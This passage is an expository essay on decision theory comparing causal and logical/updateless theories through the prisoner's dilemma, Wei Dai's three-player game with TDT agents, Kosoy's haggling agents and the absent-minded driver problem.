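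A commenter answered that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because the father's existence did not depend on it in the way the son's does. The two choices would then not be linked. Schwarz replied that his case requires only that the son has *reason to believe* the choices were the same. They disagree partly about which decisions count as one procedure facing one problem, the same question that made approximate copies troublesome.

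Even for exact copies, the third premise has two readings. It may mean that agents running the same procedure on the same input will act alike, which a causal theorist can accept. Or it may mean that each agent, when deliberating, should evaluate its options as if it were choosing for all the agents. The argument depends on this second, stronger reading, which causal theorists deny.

### The case for judging the single agent

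The opposing argument starts from what an agent controls:

1. An agent deciding what to do chooses only its own present act.
2. In comparing acts, it should hold fixed whatever those acts cannot affect.
3. Its act cannot affect what the other agents do.
4. So it should choose the act that is best with the others' choices held fixed.

Fullhart supports this with a case he calls *Dictatorship*. A regime controls 100,000 people with bracelets that can shock them. One afternoon the bracelets fail for a few minutes. If everyone takes their bracelet off at once, they can overthrow the regime. Anyone who takes theirs off while others don't faces years of torture and then execution. The people cannot communicate. They would do best if they all took their bracelets off, but each can be nearly certain that somebody will lose their nerve. Fullhart concludes that each should keep the bracelet on.

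Fullhart describes the conflict as between an *Act Perspective*, which takes as given whatever the agent knows about others' behavior, and a *Pattern Perspective*, which compares whole combinations of acts. It is consistent to say that each prisoner ought to defect and that the two together ought to cooperate, because the statements compare different sets of options. But an agent can act on only one of them. Fullhart compares the perspectives to two advisers with the same values, one of whom ignores information that the other uses. In his view, the agent should listen to the better-informed adviser, which is the Act Perspective.

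*Dictatorship* is persuasive because the people in it are so different from one another. If all 100,000 ran the same program on the same input, and knew it, none of them could expect to be let down by someone else losing their nerve. Fullhart rejects the Pattern Perspective in the prisoner's dilemma because the prisoners "act independently". But copies are independent only causally, and an LDT agent that takes their shared procedure into account can fairly claim to be the adviser who ignores no information. A causal agent also knows about the shared procedure, but the two agents disagree about whether that knowledge should change what an agent holds fixed.

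One objection to the first premise concerns agents who make several choices. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed considers the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. This principle seems to explain why causal agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed argues that whatever supports it also supports a version for sequences of acts, and shows that CDT violates the sequential version.

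In his example, *Newcomb Insurance*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals, in dollars, are:

| Acts | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
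|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so it will later bet that she was right. Knowing this, a causal agent that thinks she predicted one box will take one box, for an expected $125. But taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would have paid $50 more, whatever she predicted. If the agent thinks she predicted two boxes, it takes both and expects $25, but taking one box and betting that she was wrong would have guaranteed $75. Either way, CDT leads to a dominated pair of acts.

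In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz accepts the result but denies that it matters. He argues that when the agent chooses its boxes, it does not yet control its bet, so it should treat its later act as it would treat another agent's. He calls the could-have-done-better principle "clearly indefensible" for groups of agents. Two defectors would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about, and outcomes that an agent cannot bring about are irrelevant to what it should do. This makes the per-agent standard consistent, but it requires an agent to treat its own future choices as if they were someone else's.

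A harder case for the per-agent standard came up in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*. A reader described three identical autopilots whose commands go to a majority vote, and Schwarz reworked the case with human pilots. Three pilots who have the same data vote on whether to continue or divert. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have impaired one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote decides the outcome only if the other two disagree, which suggests that one of them is impaired. Voting to divert is therefore never worse and sometimes better, with the others' votes held fixed. If all three reason this way, they divert a plane that is almost certainly fine. Schwarz concedes that CDT seems to recommend this, that the intuitive answer is to continue, and that the case is "at first glance, perplexing". Selfishness cannot explain the result, because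 the pilots all want the same thing.

Schwarz's favorite case for holding the agent's situation fixed is blackmail. A man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nothing the man does will influence future blackmailers. FDT can tell him to refuse, because people who would refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

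A commenter replied that refusing does badly only in situations that refusers rarely meet. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on a population-wide average than purely selfish causal agents, but he doesn't think that average is an adequate test. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, so a refuser gets no credit for avoiding blackmail. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove his test is better, and says that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail "from neutral premises".

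In the 99-to-1 population, unlike in the blackmail case, both types are equally likely to meet a cooperator. An LDT agent therefore cannot defend its theory by saying that it avoids bad situations that causal agents face. It has to rely on the connection between its own choice and its copies' choices.

### An opponent that plays what UDT would play

In 2014, participants in an online forum argued over a simpler version of the same conflict. The discussion had begun with the 99-to-1 population, which one participant thought refuted claims that UDT is optimal. Defenders of UDT replied that the causal agents were just free riders.

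The critic then proposed a single opponent in place of a population. This opponent is a program that works out what UDT would do against it and does the same, no matter who is actually playing. If UDT defected, the program would defect too, so UDT cooperates. The program consequently cooperates with everybody, and a causal agent can exploit it. One can build a similar program around CDT, which defects against everybody. With the payoffs used here, the player gets:

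| | Opponent contains UDT | Opponent contains CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **UDT plays** | 5 | 1 |
| **CDT plays** | 6 | 1 |

The critic kept the opponent the same and replaced only the player. Against the program that contains UDT, CDT gets 6 and UDT gets 5, and against the other program they tie, so CDT never does worse. UDT's main defender replaced both the player and the copy inside the opponent. UDT does better on that comparison, because it gets 5 against an opponent containing UDT, while CDT gets 1 against an opponent containing CDT.

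The defender objected that a program containing a perfect copy of the player must be reading the player's mind. The critic disagreed, arguing that the program uses a fixed piece of code and that it is a coincidence if UDT runs the same code, as if UDT's source code were the number 1893463 and the program had that number written into it. UDT might still use some irrelevant memory to tell itself apart from the copy, and defect. To prevent this, the critic let the program fill in such memories at random, from the range the player would have thought possible. The player could then no longer be sure that it differed from the copy in any way it could exploit.

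These arguments do not settle which comparison to make, because the two sides are describing different games. The opponent does what UDT would do in one game and what *the player* would do in the other. The games are the same when the player is a UDT agent but can differ when the player is a causal agent. Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever *UDT* would take one box, a causal agent can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The critic noted that the claim that UDT is optimal assumes that every "you" in a problem changes along with the theory.

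Replacing only the player corresponds to per-agent optimality, and replacing the copy too corresponds to type-level optimality. Supporters of either standard can calculate the other side's figures correctly and still consider them irrelevant.

### Maximizing the utility of everyone who uses a theory

Later in the same discussion, the critic proposed a theory whose followers would, by definition, do better than followers of any other. Under this theory, an agent should follow whichever decision theory *D* maximizes the expected lifetime utility of all the agents that use *D*, given the agent's prior beliefs about the world. The critic admitted having no idea what the theory recommends in any situation.

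The proposal's phrase "all the agents that use *D*" could refer to their total utility or their average utility, and the two readings select different theories. Suppose the running example contains 1,000 agents. At the averages already given, the 990 LDT agents collect about 4,900 points in total and the 10 CDT agents about 60. Total utility therefore selects LDT, mainly because LDT has more followers, while average utility selects CDT, whose few followers average 5.95 because they live among cooperators. A theory whose only user happened to be born rich might beat both. The critic had earlier joked that one should find out which decision theories are created only by universes that treat them well, and use one of those.

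Switching theories would also change the average payoffs that were the reason to switch. If the LDT agents all converted to CDT because CDT agents average 5.95, they would each get 1. To use the proposal as advice, an agent has to specify whose choices change when it considers a different *D*. If only its own choice changes, it should defect, but if the choices of every agent now running its procedure change too, it should cooperate whenever *x* is above 1/5.

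## How a causal agent outscores cooperators in a mixed population

The causal agents' one-point lead in the running example does not depend on there being ninety-nine cooperators to each defector. An LDT agent that cooperates averages 5*x*. A causal agent gets 6 from each LDT partner and 1 from each causal one, for an average of 6*x* + (1 − *x*). Sorting the difference by the kind of partner gives

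lead = *x* × (6 − 5) + (1 − *x*) × (1 − 0) = 1

A defector scores one point more than a cooperator when both meet the same type of partner, whether cooperator or defector. Random matching gives the two types the same mix of partners, so defectors lead by one point whatever the mix.

| Share of LDT agents (*x*) | LDT average | Causal average | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
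| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The causal agents lose their lead in the last row because LDT agents also defect when their share of the population is below the threshold of 1/5. Above that threshold, both groups' average payoffs fall together as LDT agents become rarer. A causal agent in the third row still earns one point more than the cooperators in that row, but less than half of what cooperators earn in the first row.

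The causal agents' lead is constant only because both gaps in the payoff table are 1. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 8 instead of 6, the lead would be 1 + 2*x*, which is largest when causal agents are rarest. But both gaps are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so defectors outscore cooperators whatever their share of the population.

The lead is larger in a small population because a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator does, and either type scores 5 points more when it meets a cooperator instead of a defector. The lead among *N* agents is therefore 1 + 5/(*N* − 1), or 1.005 for a thousand agents and 3.5 for three.

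### Hofstadter's twenty correspondents

Hofstadter's 1983 experiment ended with fourteen defectors and six cooperators. Each cooperator collected $3 from each of the five other cooperators and nothing from the defectors, for a total of $15. Each defector collected $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. Hofstadter reports the same winnings, and his letter had warned the players that defectors would come out ahead whatever the numbers. With *n* cooperators among the twenty players, each defector earns *n* + 22 dollars more than each cooperator.

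If all six cooperators had defected instead, everyone would have received $19, which is more than the six got by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperators do better than they would under universal defection only if there are at least eight of them. The six were not a type in the sense used here, because they had no procedure in common. For example, the philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, while Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

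Another player, Scott Buresh, started out much as an LDT agent would. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. But he ignored his resemblance to the other players when he made his own choice. He treated the predicted number as fixed, worked out that a defector would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, and defected. Hofstadter points out that this calculation favors defecting no matter how many cooperators one assumes.

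The letter also told the players to make as much money as they could, not to try to win. They were therefore to prefer $30 with ten other cooperators and nine defectors ahead of them over $19 with nobody ahead. LDT agents in the running example have the same priorities, since they accept 4.95 and second place over 1 and a tie. They would choose differently if finishing second had further consequences. In a later discussion of the mixed population, one commenter supposed that the causal agents could build on their lead after the game and eventually take over the world. In that case, the LDT agents would defect from the start.

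### Wei Dai's three-player game

The payoffs in the running example come from a puzzle that Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, posed in August 2009. Yudkowsky had just posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an outline of TDT, on the forum LessWrong. Dai replied with what he called a simple example where "TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins".

The host of the game is Omega, a powerful being that LessWrong's writers often use to set up such problems. The game runs as follows:

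1. Omega builds two AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, so neither cares about the other's success.
2. You design a third AI and submit it, knowing how the first two work.
3. Omega shows your AI's source code to the other two.
4. Omega picks two of the three at random to play one prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which of the others it is facing.

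Suppose you submit a causal agent. Each TDT agent reasons that its partner is equally likely to be the other TDT agent or yours. If it cooperates, the other TDT agent will cooperate too, while yours will defect, so it expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, either partner will defect, and it gets 1. Both TDT agents therefore cooperate. Your agent always faces one of them, so it earns 6 by defecting.

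If you submit a TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and yours earns 5. You therefore do better by submitting the causal agent, and Dai notes that this holds whether you follow CDT or TDT. The other two AIs read your agent's code before they move, so your submission causally affects what they do, and both theories assign it the same consequences.

Dai compares the 6 points you earn by submitting a causal agent with the 5 you would earn by submitting a TDT agent. Your causal agent also finishes 3.5 points ahead of the TDT agents, which matches the formula for small populations with three players, but Dai's argument does not depend on that lead.

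### Would a TDT agent replace itself?

A decision theory has *reflective stability* when an agent following it would not choose to replace it with another. Yudkowsky considered this a major advantage of TDT over CDT. A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem, and can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, will turn itself into an agent that takes one box, because it expects to do better by its own standards. Yudkowsky claimed that self-modifying CDT agents would end up with a crippled version of TDT, and that TDT agents would have no reason to change.

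Dai applied the test to TDT. Suppose you are a TDT agent who must play the three-player game, and you can rewrite your own code first. Becoming an agent that defects would raise your payoff from 5 to 6, so you would give up TDT. Omega's two agents cannot modify themselves, which rules out the usual objection that the other TDT agents would make the same change and everyone would end up with 1.

Yudkowsky answered that a TDT agent should never want to become a causal agent. Any reason to become one should instead make it defect without changing its code, because a timeless theory is supposed to give the same answer at different times. Dai replied that the change of code is a disguise. Omega's agents see your code only after you have rewritten it, so they cannot tell you from a player who was a causal agent all along. Another participant doubted that the disguise would work, because if TDT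 agents often had reason to pose as causal agents, anyone who met an apparent causal agent would suspect a trick.

Yudkowsky could also argue that the game falls outside the class of problems for which he claimed stability, those in which an agent's payoff depends on the type of decision it makes and not on the exact algorithm that produced it. In Dai's game, a causal agent earns 6 by defecting. A TDT agent whose theory recommended defecting would earn 1, because the other two would follow the same recommendation. The payoff for defecting therefore depends on the algorithm behind it, so this defense is correct but limited.

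It narrows the claim considerably. The class includes a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of *whoever is playing*, but not one against agents who follow TDT regardless of who is playing, and an agent that meets strangers will face such opponents. A participant who returned to Dai's comment seventeen years later made a related point about UDT. The formal versions developed since 2009 were meant to solve games in which all the players want the same outcome, which include Newcomb's problem but not the prisoner's dilemma.

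Yudkowsky also asked how the two TDT agents came to be in the game if submitting a causal agent is always the sensible choice. Three designers who all took Dai's advice would submit three causal agents and get 1 each, whereas three TDT agents would have earned them 5 each. Dai's game avoids this only because Omega built two of the players. The example therefore shows that TDT can be unstable when one agent has an option that the agents reasoning like it lack, but not that a group of TDT agents who could all change would want to.

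### Deterrence by defection

The TDT agents in Dai's game read your code before they move, so Yudkowsky suggested that they might adopt a policy of defecting whenever you submit a causal agent. If you expected this, you would submit a TDT agent, because it would score 5 and a causal agent would score 1.

If the threat fails and they face a causal agent, the TDT agents get 1 by carrying it out instead of the 2.5 they would get by cooperating. Whether they should adopt the policy depends on which side settles its policy first and which side adjusts. You might decide to submit a causal agent whatever they threaten, and if they know that, they might give in. Dai conceded that the game has at least two equilibria for a TDT designer, and that the designer submits a causal agent in only one of them. He asked how to choose between them, and Yudkowsky said that who acts first in such negotiations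 is an open problem.

Dai tried to remove the threat by changing the game. In his first revision, Omega creates its agents after you have designed yours. It writes your agent's code into their beliefs as a given, but they know nothing about you. Yudkowsky replied that they could still infer that somebody had chosen to submit a defector. In a second revision, you play for yourself, after the TDT agents have seen your code and moved. Dai then added that everyone knows most of the players Omega selects were causal agents from the beginning.

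This addition makes the threat much weaker. The TDT agents cannot distinguish a converted player from an original causal agent, so they would have to punish both, and punishment cannot deter a player who never considered being anything else. Dai admitted that he did not know how to make this notion of credibility precise. For these payoffs, a simple version is possible. Let *d* be the fraction of players who started out as TDT agents, and suppose the threat always keeps them from converting. The TDT agents then average

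5*d* + 1 × (1 − *d*) = 1 + 4*d*

If they make no threat, every player defects against them and they average 2.5. The threat is worth making only when *d* is above 3/8. If more than 5/8 of the players were causal from the start, the TDT agents do better by putting up with them. (This treats the TDT agents as choosing one policy for all the players they might face, and it ignores any counter-threat.)

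Another commenter proposed a version without a designer. Alice and Bob are born in separate parallel universes, each with a large population of TDT agents. Alice follows TDT, but a random mutation makes Bob a causal agent. Each plays many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbors who cannot tell what kind of agent they are facing. Bob's life will go better than Alice's, and because he became a causal agent by chance, there is no designer to deter.

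The causal agents in the running example are in Bob's position. If the LDT majority punished them by defecting, each causal agent would lose 4.95 points and each LDT agent 3.95, and the punishment wouldn't lead any agent to change its theory. Yudkowsky suggested a more selective policy, in which TDT agents tolerate a few defectors but all start defecting once a noticeable number of others do. He was very unsure whether it would work. Even if it did, a minority as small as Bob's might well go unpunished.

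### Moving logically first

Yudkowsky came to think that the main difficulty was that his theory had no account of *logical* order. An agent moves logically first when the other players take its choice as settled and adjust to it, regardless of who acts first in time. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window moves logically first, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. The causal agent in Dai's game has a similar advantage, because it will defect whatever the TDT agents do, and they read its code and respond as best they can.

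Dai suggested that logical order might depend on who can simulate whom. If only one of two players can simulate the other, the simulator has to take the other's choice as given, so the player being simulated moves first. Agents could then win because they were unable to follow their opponents' reasoning, a possibility Dai called "stupid winners" and found troubling. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this happens, since a central intuition behind his theory is that more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent. He added that an agent need not adjust to everything an opponent does, and could decide in advance to respond to offers but ignore threats. Moving logically first is also no advantage in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the first mover loses to anyone who can predict the move.

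Yudkowsky then compared the causal agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. A population of TDT agents might go on cooperating if it contained a few such pieces of cardboard, and the cardboard would score well, but that would not make it smarter than the agents it beat. It could not adapt to a more complicated situation, just as a causal agent benefits from moving logically first in Dai's game but loses in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky also thought that a designer who submits the cardboard because the TDT agents will respond by cooperating is using TDT's way of thinking, not CDT's.

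The comparison shows why a high score need not be a sign of good reasoning, but causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's outline criticizes philosophers for deciding what is reasonable before they look at which agents get the most money, and it ends with the claim that "rational agents win". Someone who holds that view cannot easily dismiss the causal agent's 6 as luck that a piece of cardboard could have had. Dai wondered whether his demand for an explanation of stupid winners was like a two-boxer's demand to know why the foolish one-boxers keep getting rich. He also pressed Yudkowsky on the conflict between the two goals he had set for his theory, and asked whether it wasn't worse for a TDT agent to refuse to change itself into something that wins the three-player game than to be unstable.

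### The advantage of a small group

Yudkowsky thinks an agent could benefit from belonging to a small group whose members reason alike but differently from everyone else. If an agent in a large group defects, its partner very probably defects too, so the large group does best to cooperate. A small group may profit from defecting, because a member's defection hardly affects its partner's choice. The minority in the red rooms is in the same position, and the argument for defecting fails in the same way here if every small group can use it.

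He argued that an agent can keep or waste the independence it starts with but cannot create more. Suppose an LDT agent decides to let random noise influence its choice so that it will no longer match its copies. Its copies have the same motive and will do the same. Bob has his independence by mutation, and Alice could not get it by wishing to be like him, because all her neighbors would wish for the same thing.

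Yudkowsky suspected that people designing AI systems were in Alice's position. Designers in distant parts of the universe might be working through the same argument, and then none could count on being the exception. He said he would not risk relying on any of this reasoning in practice.

### The puzzle restated

Dai returned to the problem in 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which lists it among the unsolved difficulties as "2TDT-1CDT". Here Dai replaces the three players with a mixed population like the one in the running example, and asks what it implies that the causal agents outscore the others.

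The complaint had changed since 2009. In the comments on the post, Dai accepted that a UDT agent in this population would not want to become a causal agent, because it would reason that if its procedure chose to change, the other UDT agents would change too and everyone would be worse off. But he was puzzled that a causal agent has no reason to become a UDT agent either. In the running example, changing would lower its score from 5.95 to 4.95. If UDT were a clear advance in decision theory, one might expect agents who understood it to want to adopt it, and Dai thought that without this argument UDT lost one of the main points in its favor.

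One commenter did not consider this a serious problem for UDT, arguing that any agent gains when others believe their choices are linked to its own and it knows that they are not, much as anyone gains from being able to cheat unnoticed. This describes the source of the advantage fairly well, but it suggests that the LDT agents have made a mistake. Dai answered a similar suggestion by saying that nobody is being tricked. Everyone knows that the population includes causal agents and how likely a partner is to be one. In the running example, an LDT agent correctly assigns a 1% chance to meeting a partner whose choice is unconnected with its own, and it cooperates anyway.

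Another commenter thought the causal agent benefits from being able to decide differently from the rest of the population, not from using CDT. A UDT agent with slightly different source code might defect against the others too. Dai found that possibility worrying because supporters of UDT hope its followers will cooperate despite small differences in their code. If they would not, UDT would do little to produce cooperation in practice, since there is no reason to expect all UDT agents to run identical programs.

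A case from the 2009 discussion supports the commenter. All three players are TDT agents, and they agree that A and B will certainly make the same choice and that C's choice is unconnected to theirs. Suppose the game and payoffs are otherwise as before. If C defects, A and B each expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. C expects A and B to cooperate whatever it does, so it defects and gets 6, the same as the causal agent got.

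However, being uncorrelated with the majority is not enough for an agent to outscore it. Dai considered the game with the numbers reversed, so that one TDT agent faces two causal agents. The causal agents defect against everybody, so the TDT agent defects too and all three get 1. Dai took this asymmetry as evidence that the puzzle is about decision theory, and not just about group size or how widely the agents care about others. A minority gains a lead only when the majority cooperates because its own members' choices are correlated. LDT agents cooperate for this reason when they are common enough, but causal agents never do.

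### Kosoy's response

The most technical response came from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism. She proposed agents that haggle, each starting by trying for the best payoff it considers possible and gradually lowering its demands. When a group of agents can guarantee its members the payoffs they demand, the group locks in its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering their demands until another group forms.

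Kosoy first said that three such agents in Dai's game would reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, one in which no player can gain without another losing. Which outcome they reached would depend on their *priors*, the beliefs they started with. All three would cooperate if their priors were identical, but if the third had a different prior, it might defect while the other two cooperated. The payoffs would then be 2.5, 2.5 and 6, which is also efficient, because any change that helped the first two would hurt the third. She thought it unavoidable that no prior is best in every situation. In chicken, for example, any sensible agent will swerve for a rock that always goes straight, but two identical sensible agents would have to decide who goes straight by something like a coin flip. The rock therefore does better against a sensible agent than that agent's twin does.

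Dai objected that a rock is not a decision theory, and that his puzzle was why a causal agent should want to change. He asked what would happen if two haggling agents met a causal one. He guessed that Kosoy might mean the causal agent could become a haggler whose prior still allowed it to defect, and asked her to explain how it would choose that prior.

While working out her answer, Kosoy found that some of her earlier claims were wrong. Two hagglers reach an efficient outcome in a two-player game if they are similar enough to lower their demands at about the same pace, but sufficiently different hagglers can end up defecting against each other. She still claimed that each haggler eventually gets at least as much as it could guarantee by itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

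To answer Dai's question, she modeled a causal agent as a learning algorithm that can also learn, more slowly, which algorithm to use. She argued that this agent would learn to become a haggler in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the three-player game, at least one kind of haggler would do no worse than a causal agent.

If that is right, a causal agent that switches to the right theory loses nothing. But a haggler can match the causal agent's 6 in Dai's game only by defecting while the other two cooperate. Kosoy's proposal would therefore weaken the complaint that causal agents have reason to keep their theory, but defectors would still outscore cooperators.

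Dai found Kosoy's revised account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior and said an arbitrary choice would be unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that priors are subjective. An agent does well in the kinds of world that are likely under its prior, and no prior does best in every kind of world.

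## Whether cooperating copies care about each other

In the running example, an agent that defects gains one point and lowers its partner's payoff by five. If every player in a game received the same payoff, nobody could gain by making another player worse off, and much of the conflict between the per-agent and type-level standards would disappear.

### When every player gets the same payoff

In such a game, the combination of choices with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium. No player can do better by switching alone, because a switch that raised one player's payoff would raise everyone's, and then the original combination would not have been the best. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applies simple properties of these games to elections in which the voters want the same outcome but hold different information. When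 everybody votes as their own information suggests, the group may decide better than any one member would. If it does, strategic voters have an equilibrium in which they do at least as well as the group does that way.

Copies all follow the same strategy, so they cannot use every combination of strategies. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that their best common strategy is still a Nash equilibrium if they can randomize. In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. Each taxi gets 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both always take the group going home, either could raise both payoffs from 1 to 2 by switching alone. If each tosses a coin to choose a group, they average 1.5, and neither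 can change that alone, because the other is equally likely to serve either group.

The proof turns a gain for one player into a gain for all:

1. Suppose one player could raise the common payoff by switching alone to some act.
2. Let every player in the same position move a tiny probability ε to that act instead.
3. The chance that exactly one player's act changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε² at most.
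4. When ε is small enough, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from simultaneous ones, so the original strategy was not the best common one.

The argument uses only tiny shifts, so it applies to any common strategy that small shifts cannot improve, even if a very different strategy would give a higher payoff.

The theorem helps with the three pilots, who each had reason to vote to divert, although a sound plane would be diverted if all three did. Because they share one goal, some common strategy is best for them as a group, and none of them has a reason to depart from it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that one of them is impaired and votes to divert, and that diverting in that case gains as much as diverting a sound plane loses. The best strategy for a healthy pilot is then to vote to divert about once in three thousand times. A sound plane will almost never get the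 two votes needed to divert it, but when one pilot is impaired, only one healthy pilot has to vote to divert.

However, always voting to divert is also an equilibrium, because no pilot can change the result alone. The per-agent standard therefore allows the best strategy but doesn't rule out others. In another version of the taxi game, each group needs both taxis, which get 1 if they go to the same group and 0 if they split up. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but it averages 0.5, the lowest average of any strategy they could share.

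When all players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium. This guarantees that UDT is best for an agent whose partners also use it, but the agent might do better with something else if they don't. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent can use UDT without assuming that anyone else does.

### The absent-minded driver

A single forgetful person can be in the same position as a team of copies. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) retells the story of a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The first highway exit is hazardous and has a payoff of 0, the second leads home and has a payoff of 4, and missing both means a night in a hotel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. As *absent minded driver dilemma* points out, his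 two decisions are correlated only because of his poor memory, and the problem needs no predictor.

Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he reaches the hotel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for an expected payoff of

*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is largest when *p* is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

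Would he want to depart from this plan once he is at an exit? In nine average trips, he reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times, so he should think it 3/5 likely that he is at the first. Suppose he holds his behavior at the other exit fixed, as a causal agent would. Continuing from the first exit is worth 2, because he will then go home with probability 1/3 and to the hotel with probability 2/3. Continuing from the second is worth 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, and that of exiting is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, which is also 8/5. He has no reason to change his plan, as the theorem implies. (The figure exceeds 4/3 because it counts every trip that gets past the first exit twice, and those trips never pay 0.)

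Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox*, respond to the debate that their example started. They think the puzzle is sharpest when the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue, for a payoff of 1. But on reaching an exit he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he acts on this, he will leave at the first exit and get 0.

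Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. They argued that the driver can determine only what he does at the exit he has reached, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. Causal theorists and supporters of LDT disagree about copies in much the same way, but this dispute is about one man who wants to get home.

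The disagreement affects what the driver should do if he starts with a bad plan, such as always exiting. Under that plan he never reaches the second exit, so he knows he is at the first. A causal driver values continuing at 4, because he expects to exit next time. An evidential driver values it at 1, because he expects to continue next time too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a similar case to separate the two theories, and shows that a game of this kind always has an equilibrium in the causal sense.

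The driver can also go wrong if he treats his choice as settling what happens at both exits but still gives the second exit extra weight because he visits it so often. The only plan he would then stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than 4/3. He has counted the connection between the two exits once in his beliefs and again in his choice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) therefore defines equilibria by a decision theory together with a rule for forming beliefs, and gives causal and evidential agents different rules.

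The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, either of whom might arrive first. Their symmetric equilibrium is the driver's best plan, but they also have an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues arrives first, so they average 2. The driver cannot match this because he cannot tell which of the two he is, and copies are limited in the same way. Emmons and colleagues estimated that in between 36% and 60% of randomly generated common-payoff games, the best strategy for all players to share involves randomizing, and in those games players free to act differently could usually improve on it.

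### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a team can be described as one forgetful agent, and a forgetful agent can also be described as a team of copies. Neither description fits two selfish prisoners, because even exact copies can want different things if their goals refer to themselves. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Two selfish copies both want "my payoff" to be high, but each means its own payoff.

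The proof fails because of this difference. Suppose two copies both cooperate, and each then starts defecting with a small probability ε. Each gains ε from its own change and loses 5ε from its partner's. In a symmetric common-payoff game, these two effects would be equal, so any switch that helped when one player made it alone would also help when every player shifted slightly toward it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effects have opposite signs, and each player has a reason to depart from the best common strategy.

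The theorem allows for small differences in what the players want. Emmons and colleagues showed that if the players' payoffs are nearly equal, no player can gain much by leaving the best common strategy. But the difference is large when a defector gets 6 and its partner gets 0. They left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because it loses its essential structure if both players get the same payoff. If each player received the sum of the two payoffs, for example, cooperation would dominate, just as it does among agents that value a partner's payoff as much as their own.

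### Caring about a larger group

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post suggested that the cooperators in the mixed population behave as if they had made this change. If two groups each choose the strategy that maximizes their own average score, and one group is much smaller, the smaller group will have the higher average. The members of the larger group are "handicapped" by caring about more agents, not by their decision theory. They would not want to become selfish, because that would leave their group worse off.

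The claim that cooperating copies care about each other is hard to refute from the running example. Suppose a causal agent values the total payoff of its type. By defecting, it gains 1 for itself and takes 5 from its partner, who belongs to its type with probability *x*. The expected loss to its type is 5*x*, so it cooperates when 5*x* is greater than 1, exactly as a selfish LDT agent does.

| | Selfish LDT agent | Causal agent that values its type's total |
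|---|---|---|
| **Cost of cooperating** | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected benefit it counts** | 5*x*, from copies that cooperate too | 5*x*, to members of its type |
| **Cooperates when** | *x* > 1/5 | *x* > 1/5 |

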